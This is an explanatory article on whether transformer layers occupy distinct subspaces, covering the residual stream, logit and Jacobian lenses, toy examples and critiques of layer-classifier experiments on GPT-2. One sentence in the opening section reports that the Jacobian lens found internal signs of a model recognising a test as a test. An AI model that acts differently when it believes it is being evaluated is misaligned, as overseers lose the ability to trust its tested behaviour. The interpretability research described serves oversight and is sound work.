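# Do the layers of a transformer occupy distinct subspaces? What projections of hidden states can and cannot show

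## Hidden states, the residual stream and what "distinct subspaces" can mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then revises each list in a series of steps called layers and uses the final result to predict the next token. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per number, so a token traces a path through that space from one layer to the next.

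When researchers project these points from several layers into a two-dimensional plot, each layer often forms its own cluster. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution and Migration of Different Layer Embedding in LLMs*, used such plots to test the hypothesis that the layers, and the vectors the model starts from, "each occupy distinct subspaces". That phrase can mean at least four things, and one may be true of a model while the others are false.

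A model's last step is to multiply the final hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a hidden state from the middle of the model. The explainer *J-Space* describes this as asking which token would come out if all later layers contributed nothing. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from hidden states to the model's weights. A reading of "Paris" at layer 6 of 12 is informative only if the direction that represents "Paris" after layer 12 also represents it, at least approximately, after layer 6.

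Huang and colleagues object that training fits the unembedding to the last layer, and that there is no ground truth for checking its output at other layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, says the logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The paper replaces it with a "Jacobian lens", which measures how a small change in each layer's hidden state alters the final hidden state and averages this over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix maps a middle state to the final layer before the unembedding is applied. In safety audits, the lens has found internal signs that a model recognised a test as a test. Even with the correction, the readings from roughly the first third of the layers stayed noisy.

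### From token to hidden state

GPT-2 small is a convenient example. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) introduced the GPT-2 family, which researchers still use for this sort of work because the models are small and public. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in every hidden state, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. It stores the vocabulary as a table of about 38.6 million numbers, with one row of 768 numbers per token. Each token's row is its input embedding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the token's position in the text to this embedding, and the sum enters the first layer.

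Twelve layers follow, each with two parts. The first is attention, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as at heart a weighted sum. For each token, the model computes similarity scores with itself and every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. GPT-2 small does this in twelve parallel "heads" of 64 dimensions each. The second part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it (typically to four times its width), applies a function that pushes negative values towards zero, and uses a second matrix to bring the vector back to 768 numbers. The MLP works on each position separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention.

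Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. With h(l) for the hidden state after layer l, and the input as layer 0, a layer computes

a(l) = h(l) + Attention(norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = a(l) + MLP(norm(a(l)))

where the attention term also draws on the earlier tokens. If u(l) stands for both additions together, this is just h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l). Apply the rule twelve times and the last hidden state of GPT-2 small comes out as the input embedding plus 24 further vectors, twelve from attention and twelve from MLPs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and think of it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

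The "norm" in the formulas is layer normalisation. It takes the 768 numbers of one vector, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each number by learned amounts. GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, which means that attention and the MLP read a normalised copy of the stream while the stream continues unscaled. (The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition.) The stream's length can therefore change from layer to layer. The outputs of attention and the MLP depend little on that length, since a vector ten times as long has almost the same normalised copy. But an update of fixed size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

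After the last layer, the model applies one extra normalisation and then the unembedding. GPT-2 uses the same 50,257-row table for the embedding and the unembedding, a practice called weight tying.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt accepts that a late hidden state is a sum of earlier contributions but denies that this helps much in interpreting the network. If we add a vector v to the stream at layer 6, the state at layer 10 is not the old state plus v, because layers 7 to 10 all receive a changed input and respond to it nonlinearly. Hewitt also notes that the activations of a network without residual connections can be written as a sum of this kind, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the logit lens works, so this has to be tested by experiment.

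A plot of hidden states depends on whether the states have been normalised and where in each layer they were recorded. Counting the input, GPT-2 small has 13 hidden states per token, and standard software returns all 13. In *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks whether the software takes the thirteenth before or after the final normalisation. Anyone who plots the states has to check, because normalisation alone will make the thirteenth stand apart from twelve raw states. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records vectors at six points in each layer and reports a clear separation between attention outputs and MLP outputs. Those outputs are updates, the u's of the formula, and they can separate cleanly even when the sums to which the model adds them do not.

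Not all current models have a single residual stream. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) build on designs that widen the stream and vary how the layers connect to it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four parallel streams. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a typical attention or MLP step in that model effectively uses about two of them, that the dominant stream changes with depth, and that the streams keep pointing in different directions. For such a model, one has to ask about a layer's space separately for each stream.

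### Length, mean, spread and subspace

The hidden states that a model produces at one layer for, say, 20,000 tokens form a cloud of points, which we can describe with a few quantities.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. The mean of the cloud is its average vector, called the mean offset because all tokens at that layer have this part in common. The covariance describes how the points scatter around the mean. It is a table, 768 by 768 for GPT-2 small, that shows how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the covariance to compute the directions in which the cloud is widest, and a PCA plot shows the cloud along the widest two.

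A single coordinate with very large values, called an outlier dimension, can dominate lengths, distances and covariances. GPT-2 has a few. In *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens at first appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers after the small values were discarded. But its output contained only nine different top-ranked tokens across all the prompts, all of them filler, and the paper traced these to the outlier dimensions.

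A linear subspace is a flat set of vectors that passes through zero, such as a line or plane through zero or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Adding two vectors in the subspace, or scaling one, gives another vector in it. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector, such as a line that misses zero. Here, the span of a layer means the linear subspace formed by the directions along which the layer's vectors vary around their mean. The vectors themselves lie in an affine subspace, which is the span shifted by that mean.

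The vectors from a real layer nearly always span the entire space, because 20,000 noisy vectors will vary at least slightly in every direction. In practice, researchers compare only the few directions that carry most of the variation, and they have to choose how many to keep. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares the subspaces that images and text take up inside one model. It keeps twenty directions and measures the subspaces' overlap by principal angles (0 degrees for a shared direction, 90 for perpendicular ones), with random subspaces as the baseline.

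The number of dimensions limits how distinct the spans can be. Two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 32 dimensions. If the spans of all 13 states of GPT-2 small were at right angles to one another, they could average at most 59 dimensions each. This is possible, but it is a far stronger claim than most people have in mind when they look at a plot with 13 coloured clusters.

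### Four claims in one word

In the weakest sense, two layers are distinct if their hidden states lie in different regions of the space, so that one can tell which layer a vector came from. The usual test is to train a classifier to guess the layer from the vector. A linear classifier separates the layers with flat boundaries, which are straight lines in two dimensions.

A claim about the spans of layers' hidden states is about the directions in which those states vary after subtracting each layer's mean, so it doesn't depend on where the states are centered. This is the strict sense of "subspace", and the only one the word supports mathematically.

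Interpretability researchers often use "subspace" in another sense, to mean a part of the space that carries one particular kind of information. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces*, rotate the space and divide it into parts that are as independent of each other as possible, and find that the parts are usually interpretable. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a three-dimensional subspace of this kind in GPT-2. One layer can contain subspaces for several variables, and the same subspace can persist across many layers, so evidence that the residual stream contains subspaces is not evidence that each layer has its own. If anything, *Talking Heads* suggests the opposite, since earlier layers write to the subspaces it describes and later layers read from them.

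Coordinates are the assignment of meanings to directions. Two layers may vary along all the same directions and still encode, say, the plural along different ones. This assignment is separate from the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But all the layers have to be rotated together, because each layer adds its output to the same sum, and addition makes sense only if both vectors use the same axes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this in a proof, noting that skip connections, the paths that carry h(l) past a layer unchanged, couple every layer to one shared basis.

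Skip connections give every layer of a transformer the same axes, so a vector from layer 3 can be compared with one from layer 9. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) defines the residual stream as a sequence of d-dimensional vector spaces, one per layer, which is valid but might suggest that such vectors cannot be compared. Whether training gave a direction the same meaning at both layers is still an open question.

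The distribution of hidden states does not show which directions later layers use. Each later layer multiplies the (normalised) stream by its own matrices, and a matrix's output can depend strongly on some directions and not at all on others. Two hidden states that differ only along a direction that affects none of these outputs are equivalent for the model. Identifying such a direction requires examining the weights, or changing the vector and measuring the effect on the model's output.

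### Three toy clouds

Two-dimensional examples are enough to show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. In each example below, "early" and "late" are two imaginary layers with the same number of points.

**Cloud A.** The early points are spread evenly along the x-axis from −1 to 1. The late points are the same points lifted by 10, so that (0.3, 0) becomes (0.3, 10). A horizontal line at height 5 separates the layers without a single error, and a linear classifier scores 100%. Now subtract the means, (0, 0) and (0, 10). The clouds coincide. Both vary along the x-axis and along nothing else, so their spans are identical. In the language of the last section they lie in two parallel affine subspaces over one linear subspace. (Forget to subtract the means, and the late points appear to fill two dimensions to the early points' one, a difference in span that comes entirely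 from the offset.)

A classifier can tell the layers apart in 768 dimensions if their hidden states are modestly offset along a single direction and vary little in that direction, even if they are distributed identically in the other 767. A high classifier score, such as Huang and colleagues offer in support of their hypothesis, is therefore good evidence that the layers occupy different regions but weak evidence that they span different subspaces.

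**Cloud B.** The early points are spread evenly along the x-axis from −1 to 1, and the late points along the y-axis from −1 to 1. The spans are at right angles, as distinct as spans can be, yet no straight boundary classifies more than 75% of the points correctly. If zero, the centre of both clouds, is on the "early" side of the boundary, the "late" side can contain at most half of the late points, because for every late point it contains, the mirror image on the other side of zero lies outside it. So even if all the early points are classified correctly, at most half of the late ones are, and the average of 100% and 50% is 75%. A horizontal line just above the x-axis can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

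The argument works in any number of dimensions for two clouds that are symmetric about zero. A nonlinear boundary would do better, since the rule "early if |x| > |y|" makes no mistakes except at zero. But most people train a linear classifier, which would get a mediocre score here even though the two spans are as separate as they can be.

In **cloud C**, the early layer's points evenly fill a disc centred on zero. The x-coordinate encodes grammatical number, with plural nouns on the right and singular ones on the left, and the y-coordinate encodes tense, with past above and present below. The late layer rotates every point 90 degrees anticlockwise, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). This rotation maps the disc onto itself, so the two layers' points have the same region, mean, covariance and span, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can identify a point's layer better than chance.

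A classifier trained on the early layer to tell plural from singular learns to check whether the first coordinate is positive, and it is always right. On the late layer, the first coordinate is −y, which carries tense, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The second coordinate still holds all the information about grammatical number, and someone who knew the rotation could undo it and restore the classifier's accuracy to 100%.

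The same kind of reader gives different results on the other two clouds, if one lets position along the early cloud carry number and carries the labels over point by point:

| | Best straight boundary between the layers | Spans | Reader trained on early, tested on late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 100% | identical | 100% |
| Cloud B | 75% | at right angles | 50% |
| Cloud C | 50% | identical | 50% |

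Cloud A has the best separation of the three but is the only one on which the reader still works, because the reader uses the x-coordinate and the offset lies along y. Whether the offset matters to a real model depends on whether some later layer uses y, which the two clouds cannot show.

Real hidden states may well combine an offset, some turning, and some directions that one layer uses and another does not. Three views differ over which of these dominates. The first is that each layer, like the set of input embeddings, has its own subspace, so a tool fitted to one layer should not be used on another. The second, the shared-space view, is that all layers read from and add to one common stream in which directions keep their meaning, and that the clusters in the plots come mostly from differences in length and offset. The third, drift, is that the layers share a space but the meaning of its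 directions shifts gradually with depth. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), this view is already implicit in the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that adds a learned correction for each layer.

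## The case that each layer has its own subspace

Huang, Wu, Li and Zhan most plainly stated the view that each layer has its own subspace in a draft they posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2024. They also hypothesized that the unembedding is valid only in the subspace it was trained on. If they are right, multiplying a layer-6 state by the unembedding still produces scores, but those scores need not mean anything.

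### The worry about the logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and reported that its readings of intermediate layers make intuitive sense. Huang and colleagues wanted evidence beyond intuition, because training fits the unembedding only to the last layer.

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the final states vary only along the x-axis, and the vocabulary has two tokens: "cat", with the unembedding row (1, 0.7), and "dog", with the row (−1, −2.3). Leaving normalisation aside, the final state (2, 0) scores 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". The second number in each row never affects a prediction, so training has no reason to set it to anything in particular. Now take a layer-6 state that lies off the axis, at (0, 5). It scores 3.5 for "cat" and −11.5 for "dog", and the lens shows near-certainty about "cat" on the strength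 of two numbers that training left to chance. (In GPT-2 the numbers would not be pure chance, since weight tying makes the same rows serve as input embeddings. But then a different job shaped them.)

Later work on lenses gives the worry some support. nostalgebraist added in 2021 that a variant of the decoder "dramatically helps" with some models. In *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, setting the Jacobian lens's matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, which makes explicit the logit lens's assumption that nothing needs translating between a middle layer and the last.

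The tuned lens is meant to address the same problem by learning a correction for each layer. Huang and colleagues leave it out of scope because they suspect that nobody can settle whether a readout is reasonable. They ask instead whether the layers' spaces differ.

### Three projections of GPT-2

OpenAI has not published the text on which it trained GPT-2, so Huang and colleagues used IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. For the main plot they cut 400 texts to 50 tokens each and recorded 13 states per token. That makes 260,000 vectors of 768 numbers, which they reduced to two numbers apiece in three ways: with PCA, and with t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods that try to keep near neighbours together. (A footnote concedes that the first plot may have left out the input embeddings, in which case it shows 12 states per token.)

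PCA separated the layers. t-SNE gave a cluttered picture with hints of the same separation, and UMAP gave nothing usable, which the paper attributed to UMAP itself. The paper used only PCA after that, writing that PCA had shown "the ideal result we want".

That is a poor way to choose a method, because a plot selected for agreeing with a hypothesis can't also be used to test it. The PCA result holds even though the other two methods failed. PCA is a linear projection, so if a straight line separates two groups of points in the plot, a flat boundary separates them in the full space. Layers whose clusters don't overlap in the PCA plot therefore occupy different regions of that space.

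In this first plot, layer 12 lay far from layer 11. Huang and colleagues found that the last layer's vectors were much longer than the rest, and that vector length rose roughly exponentially over the whole model. (If the software had already applied the final normalisation to the last state, that would also set it apart.) They rescaled the vectors and plotted them again. The gap disappeared, and the layers now formed a steady progression, with each layer's points shifted a little from those of the layer before. They called this "drift" and believed they were the first to visualise it.

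The second plot fits their hypothesis less well than the first. If each layer had its own subspace, there would be no particular reason for the clusters to line up in order of depth. They would line up naturally if each layer made a small addition to the residual stream.

### Guessing the layer from the vector

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear classifiers as a way to study what a network's layers contain, by training a classifier on one layer's states to predict something about the input. For a test that does not depend on a two-dimensional picture, Huang and colleagues instead pooled the states of all layers, including the input embeddings, and trained a linear classifier to predict which layer each state came from.

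A model of this kind gives each layer l a score

s(l) = w(l) · x + b(l)

where x is the hidden state, w(l) holds one learned weight for each coordinate, and b(l) is a learned constant. Its guess is the layer with the highest score.

The best accuracy was 92%, and accuracy fell as the models grew. On GPT-2 XL, the classifier reached about 60% with enough training data. Chance is about 2%, because the model's 48 layers and the input embeddings give 49 possible answers.

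The decline with size has two likely causes. A larger GPT-2 has more layers to confuse with one another, and its neighbouring layers may also be more alike. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) compared the hidden states of neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's mean, and found that they became more similar as the models got larger. If most of the errors on GPT-2 XL are confusions between neighbours, the 60% accuracy understates how well the classifier can judge depth, but neighbouring layers also overlap heavily. Huang and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the errors are between neighbours.

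Accuracy also improved with longer stretches of text, which they found strange because the test vectors came from stretches of the same length as the training vectors. The cause may simply be the amount of training data. If every token supplies a vector, longer stretches provide more data, which they had already found to improve accuracy.

How far to trust the 92% depends on how the data were split into training and test sets. With this many dimensions, a linear boundary can often fit a small training set perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports separate classifiers for each of 28 layers on six datasets, and in 152 of the 168 cases a linear classifier made no training errors. Huang and colleagues scored their classifier on a separate test set, which guards against this problem, but they took that set from the same dataset and do not say whether they divided it by text or by vector. If they divided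 it by vector, one word of a review could be in the training set and the next in the test set, and the score would partly reflect the overlap in texts.

On 17 March they added a note that they had made the code public and that a further run, with 5,000 texts from the Pile (a large collection of text from many sources), had made them confident in the results. The bigger and more varied sample is welcome, but this problem would remain if the second run divided its data in the same way.

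### The checks on GPT-2 medium

Huang and colleagues then investigated what the classifier had learned. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 numbers per state, with 1,000 texts and stretches of 30 tokens. The model has 24 layers, so there are 25 possible answers and chance accuracy is 4%. The classifier's baseline accuracy was about 83%.

They first looked for coordinates that identified the layer. Four of them, numbers 239, 581, 591 and 690, were repeatedly among the largest contributors, but masking all four reduced the accuracy only from 83.22% to 83.03%. No coordinate contributed more than about 1% to the decision for any layer, and the number of coordinates needed to reach 50% or 90% of the total contribution was nearly the same at every layer. They concluded that almost all dimensions contribute.

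This makes it unlikely that the result rests on a few outlier dimensions, at least on those four. But the layers could still differ along a single direction. In Cloud A from the previous section, the late points are the early points lifted by 10. If we rotate the page by 45 degrees, the layers still differ by one offset, but it now involves both coordinates equally. In 1,024 dimensions, an offset along a single direction chosen at random would involve nearly all the coordinates, most of them slightly, and a classifier that used only that direction would have its weights spread in much the same way.

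Next they applied the classifier, which they had trained on film reviews, to news articles. Accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. They had expected the choice of text to matter little. They suggested that punctuation might explain the drop, but did not test this.

A score of 66% is far above chance, so much of what the classifier learned about the layers carries over. The 17-point drop shows that the boundaries also depended on the kind of text. Different texts may use different directions. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) reports something similar for a newer model, although every dimension was in use at least half the time. If this is also true here, a subspace estimated from film reviews partly reflects the kind of text, and attributing it to the layer requires comparing layers on several kinds of text.

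The third check removed differences in length by scaling every vector to length 1, and accuracy fell from 83% to 64%. Length therefore helps the classifier, but its accuracy using direction alone is still sixteen times chance.

Finally, they gave the classifier random vectors with statistics matched to those of each layer, and it failed. The significance of this depends on which statistics they matched. In the text they describe the distribution of lengths, but in a caption they mention the mean and variance of each layer's sample. If they matched only the lengths, the failure confirms that length is not enough to identify the layer. If they also matched the average of every coordinate, it would suggest that mean offsets are not enough either, which would be a far more interesting result. Their description fits better with matching only the lengths.

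### Support from newer models

The view also has support apart from this one set of experiments. Skip connections give all layers the same axes, but the training objective depends only on the final prediction, so it does not require layers 3 and 9 to use those axes alike. A direction could represent one thing in an early layer and another in a later one, as long as the layers in between convert it. So anyone who wants to apply a tool fitted at one layer to another should arguably have to show that it works there.

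Later studies of newer models have mostly measured related properties rather than repeating the layer classifier. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares a wide range of modern language models and finds that the geometry of the activations (roughly, which inputs have activations close together) changes with depth. Layers at corresponding depths in different models tend to have similar geometry, so the differences between depths are not accidents of a single training run.

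A change in which hidden states are neighbours is a deeper difference between layers than an offset. Shifting or rotating a whole cloud of hidden states leaves every point with the same neighbours, so if the neighbours change, no shift or rotation will convert the earlier layer's cloud into the later one's. The two clouds could still have the same span, because stretching a cloud in one direction and squeezing it in another also changes which points are close together.

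*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines spans more directly. It studies models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families as they work out a concept from examples in the prompt. It finds the main directions of variation in each layer and measures how much these overlap between layers. Overlap was relatively low in the early layers and high in the middle and late layers, and it rose at a later depth in Qwen2.5 than in Llama.

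The low overlap among early layers is the best evidence here for distinct subspaces in the strict sense. It also fits the noisy readings that even the Jacobian lens gives in the first third of a model. But by the same measurement, the middle and late layers do not each have their own subspace, so the hypothesis holds for at most part of the network.

The main experiment by Lawson and colleagues gives equally mixed evidence. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each layer normally gets its own dictionary, but they trained a single one on the states of all layers, leaving out the input embeddings. For GPT-2 small, the dictionary had 49,152 entries, 64 times the number of dimensions in a hidden state, and each state could use only 32 of them.

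They expected an entry that became active for a token to remain active through the later layers, since the residual stream is supposed to preserve information. For a single token, however, an entry was often active at only one layer, as would be expected if each layer had its own subspace. Applying the tuned lens's corrections first, to make the layers more similar, did not clearly change this.

Across tokens, however, the same entry was active at different layers, and the variance of those layers was about a hundred times larger across tokens than within one. If the layers had spans at right angles to each other, an entry that described layer 3 would be useless at layer 9, and each entry would always be active at the same layer. The limit of 32 may also exaggerate the changes within a token, because a slight turn of the vector can make one entry displace another.

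### Why a layer classifier tests regions

Huang and colleagues conclude that they have "basically proved" that the embeddings of different layers belong to different subspaces. They have good evidence that the embeddings occupy different regions. The PCA plot and the classifier give the same result, which holds when length is removed and, more weakly, when the text is changed.

Even here, the thirteen regions need not be separate clusters. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), which studies an older type of network, points out that a low error from a linear classifier does not imply well-defined clusters. Flat boundaries can also divide one continuous band into thirteen regions.

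The argument fails when it moves from regions to spans. Suppose that all 13 states of GPT-2 small had exactly the same span and formed bell-shaped clouds of the same size and shape, and that each layer's mean lay s standard deviations further along one shared direction than the mean before it. The best boundaries would fall halfway between neighbouring means. They would correctly classify a share Φ(s/2) of the points at the two end layers, which have only one neighbour, and 2Φ(s/2) − 1 at the other eleven, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Averaged over the 13 layers, this comes to 92% when s is about 3.4. For the 25 states of GPT-2 medium, steps of about 1.8 standard deviations would give the 64% that remained after Huang and colleagues equalised the lengths. Both scores are therefore compatible with identical spans, although real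 layers are surely not this simple.

Now take the opposite case, in which the spans differ as much as one likes but every layer's cloud is symmetric about zero, as in Cloud B. Let m be the layer with the largest constant b(m). Suppose some other layer l has the highest score both at a point x and at its mirror image −x. Then

w(l) · x + b(l) > w(m) · x + b(m)

−w(l) · x + b(l) > −w(m) · x + b(m)

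Adding the two lines cancels the terms with x and leaves b(l) > b(m), which contradicts the choice of m. So for every layer except m, the classifier can correctly classify at most one point of each mirrored pair, and so at most half the points. With 13 layers, its accuracy can't exceed (1 + 12 × ½) / 13, or 54%. The limit is 52% for the 25 states of GPT-2 medium and 51% for the 49 of GPT-2 XL.

On their training text, Huang and colleagues report accuracies that all exceed these limits: 92% for their best case, 83% and 64% for GPT-2 medium, and about 60% for GPT-2 XL. Differences in span between clouds with a common centre of symmetry could not have produced such scores. The clouds must also differ in where they lie, by being off-centre or lopsided relative to one another.

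A layer's span also may not be the right thing to look for. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the states of a single layer into as many as 32,000 local regions, each with its own ten directions of variation. It does this for two layers each in a Gemma and a Llama model. In Gemma the regions mostly group tokens of the same type, and in Llama they more often group tokens by meaning. If a layer contains thousands of differently oriented regions, its span is only a rough summary of them, and two layers with the same span could still have different regions.

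The difference between regions and spans matters for the logit lens. Let U be the unembedding and m now the mean offset of a middle layer. Ignoring normalisation again,

U(x + m) = Ux + Um

The offset adds the same list of numbers to the scores of every state at that layer. This can change which token scores highest, but one fixed correction per layer would undo it. The problem in the "cat" and "dog" example was more serious because the middle state lay along a direction that the final states never used. Showing that the unembedding fails in that way would require evidence about spans or coordinates.

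The layer classifier gives no direct evidence about coordinates. It predicts only the layer number, not a word, a tense or anything else that the states represent, so it can completely fail to detect a change of coordinates like the one in Cloud C.

It also does not show that the model uses the differences between layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether it has any causal role there. Such a role is especially doubtful for the layer number, because each layer has its own weights and its computation does not require a signal in the residual stream to mark the depth.

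Huang and colleagues also wonder whether each layer uses only a subspace, which might leave models with a good deal of unused capacity. To show this, they would need a result about the span of each layer's hidden states. Their 92% result is compatible with every layer of GPT-2 small varying along all 768 directions.

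## The case that all layers share one space

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves everything already there in place. In GPT-2 small, the last hidden state is therefore a plain sum,

h(12) = h(0) + u(0) + u(1) + … + u(11)

where h(0) is the input and each u is one layer's update. Suppose the model has written a "plural" signal along some direction d by layer 3. The amount of d in the last state is the amount present after layer 3 plus whatever the later updates contribute along d. If they contribute nothing, the signal arrives at layer 12 unchanged, and every layer in between can find it in the same place. This is the basic argument for a shared space: information stays where it is unless a layer moves or cancels it.

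Information from early layers does not simply accumulate in the residual stream, because layers also erase some of what is there. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the direction of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with the direction of the stream it is added to. An update strengthens what is already in the stream if it points the same way, and erases if it points the opposite way. After an early stretch, the layers in the first half mostly erase, and around the middle the model switches to strengthening.

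A model whose layers add to a running sum can still change coordinates from layer to layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, which would make the logit lens useless. A residual layer can do this by adding the difference between the rotated vector and the old one. For the quarter-turn in Cloud C, that means adding (−y − x, x − y) to (x, y), an update about 1.4 times as long as the state itself. An update a fifth as long as the state turns it by at most 11.5 degrees, so a quarter-turn would take at least eight layers with updates of that relative size.

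nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training should avoid needless rotations. A residual layer can easily learn to leave its input alone, since it only has to output zero. And developers usually train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over a few large ones. (As a rough illustration, one change of size 12 costs 144, while twelve changes of size 1 cost 12.) These are reasons to expect a shared space, but they don't establish that a trained model has one.

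### Hewitt's objection

Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against basing the case on the architecture. Later updates respond nonlinearly to any change in the stream because of the MLP's nonlinear function, the normalisation, and attention, which draws on other positions in the text. Hewitt argues that starting with a linear step, a matrix multiplication, doesn't make a whole layer linear. It would still be useful to know that a layer ignores the directions its matrix doesn't read, but there are no such directions if the matrix reads them all.

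The objection is correct about the equation. A model that rotated its vectors at every layer would satisfy the same sum, so the sum cannot be evidence against rotation. Hewitt's comparison with networks that lack residual connections seems to be a weaker objection. In such a network, the state after layer 9 contains what layer 3 wrote only if the layers in between have learned to reproduce it. In a transformer, the state contains it by default, even before training. Hewitt allows that residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use this additive flow. Experiments are needed to show whether training stays close to the default.

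### What the logit lens showed on GPT-2

With U for the unembedding, the logit lens computes

logits(l) = U · norm(h(l))

nostalgebraist tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per state, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as text. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess in some middle layers was "oreceptor", and later layers corrected it to "oregressive". The very early layers often gave nonsense. Then came words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses, with the model's eventual choice usually ranking high by the middle layers. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.)

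In the comments, Chris Krapu asked why the lens works. Using it means assuming that if "dog" corresponds to dimension 12 at layer 2, it also does at layers 3 and 4, and Krapu saw nothing in the model's training or structure to ensure that. nostalgebraist answered, "Because the model has residual connections."

That answer covers only the axes, which all the layers have to share because they add to one sum. The layers could still change a direction's meaning together, step by step, and the points about easy learning and weight decay are needed to explain why it should stay the same.

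The readings are better evidence than either explanation. In Cloud C, where the layers shared a span but not their coordinates, a reader fitted to one layer did no better than chance on the other. With a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, such a reader would almost never rank a sensible word first. Since GPT-2's readings are sensible from the middle layers on, those layers must encode its predictions along much the same directions as the final layer.

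The logit lens's nonsense output in early layers is harder to interpret, because the model may not have formed a prediction yet, or may have encoded one along other directions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) show that a state can contain plenty of information that the lens misses. They trained classifiers to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the lens still gave very uncertain predictions. On some other models, the lens works much worse even at later layers.

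Dar and colleagues take the shared-space view furthest. They treat the whole transformer, including its weights, as operating in the space of its vocabulary, and propose that this space depends only on the tokenizer, so different models can share it. To test this, they took a model trained to classify film reviews and used the two models' embedding matrices to translate its representations for use in a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy on the reviews with no further training. Since guessing gives 50%, this suggests that the models have something in common, but it is weak evidence that they share a single space.

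### Skipping, shuffling and repeating layers

Each layer is trained to process hidden states from one depth. We can therefore test whether layers encode information in the same way by giving a layer a hidden state from a different depth and checking whether the model still works.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tested this idea most thoroughly in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. If the painters all understand the canvas the same way, one could leave some out or change their order without ruining the picture. Their main models were Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They also ran some of the tests on larger Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

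They began by skipping single layers of Llama 2, or swapping a layer with its neighbour, and measuring how well the model predicted words. Skipping an early layer had a catastrophic effect on its predictions, but either change in the middle layers did fairly little damage. They then altered progressively longer stretches of middle layers. They tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks, which cover science questions, common sense, pronouns, word prediction and mathematical word problems, and took the median score after scaling each so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the unmodified model. The Llama 2 results are a cleaner test than the BERT results because they left Llama 2's weights unchanged, whereas the standard BERT evaluation includes some retraining that lets the model adapt.

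| Change to the middle layers, from most to least harmful | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace every layer with a copy of the centre one | Scores quickly fall to guessing |
| Skip the layers | Gradual decline |
| Give all of them the same input and average their outputs | Better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than averaging |
| Run them in random order (mean of ten shuffles) | Better than reversing |
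| Average their outputs, feed the result back in, three rounds in all | Least damage |

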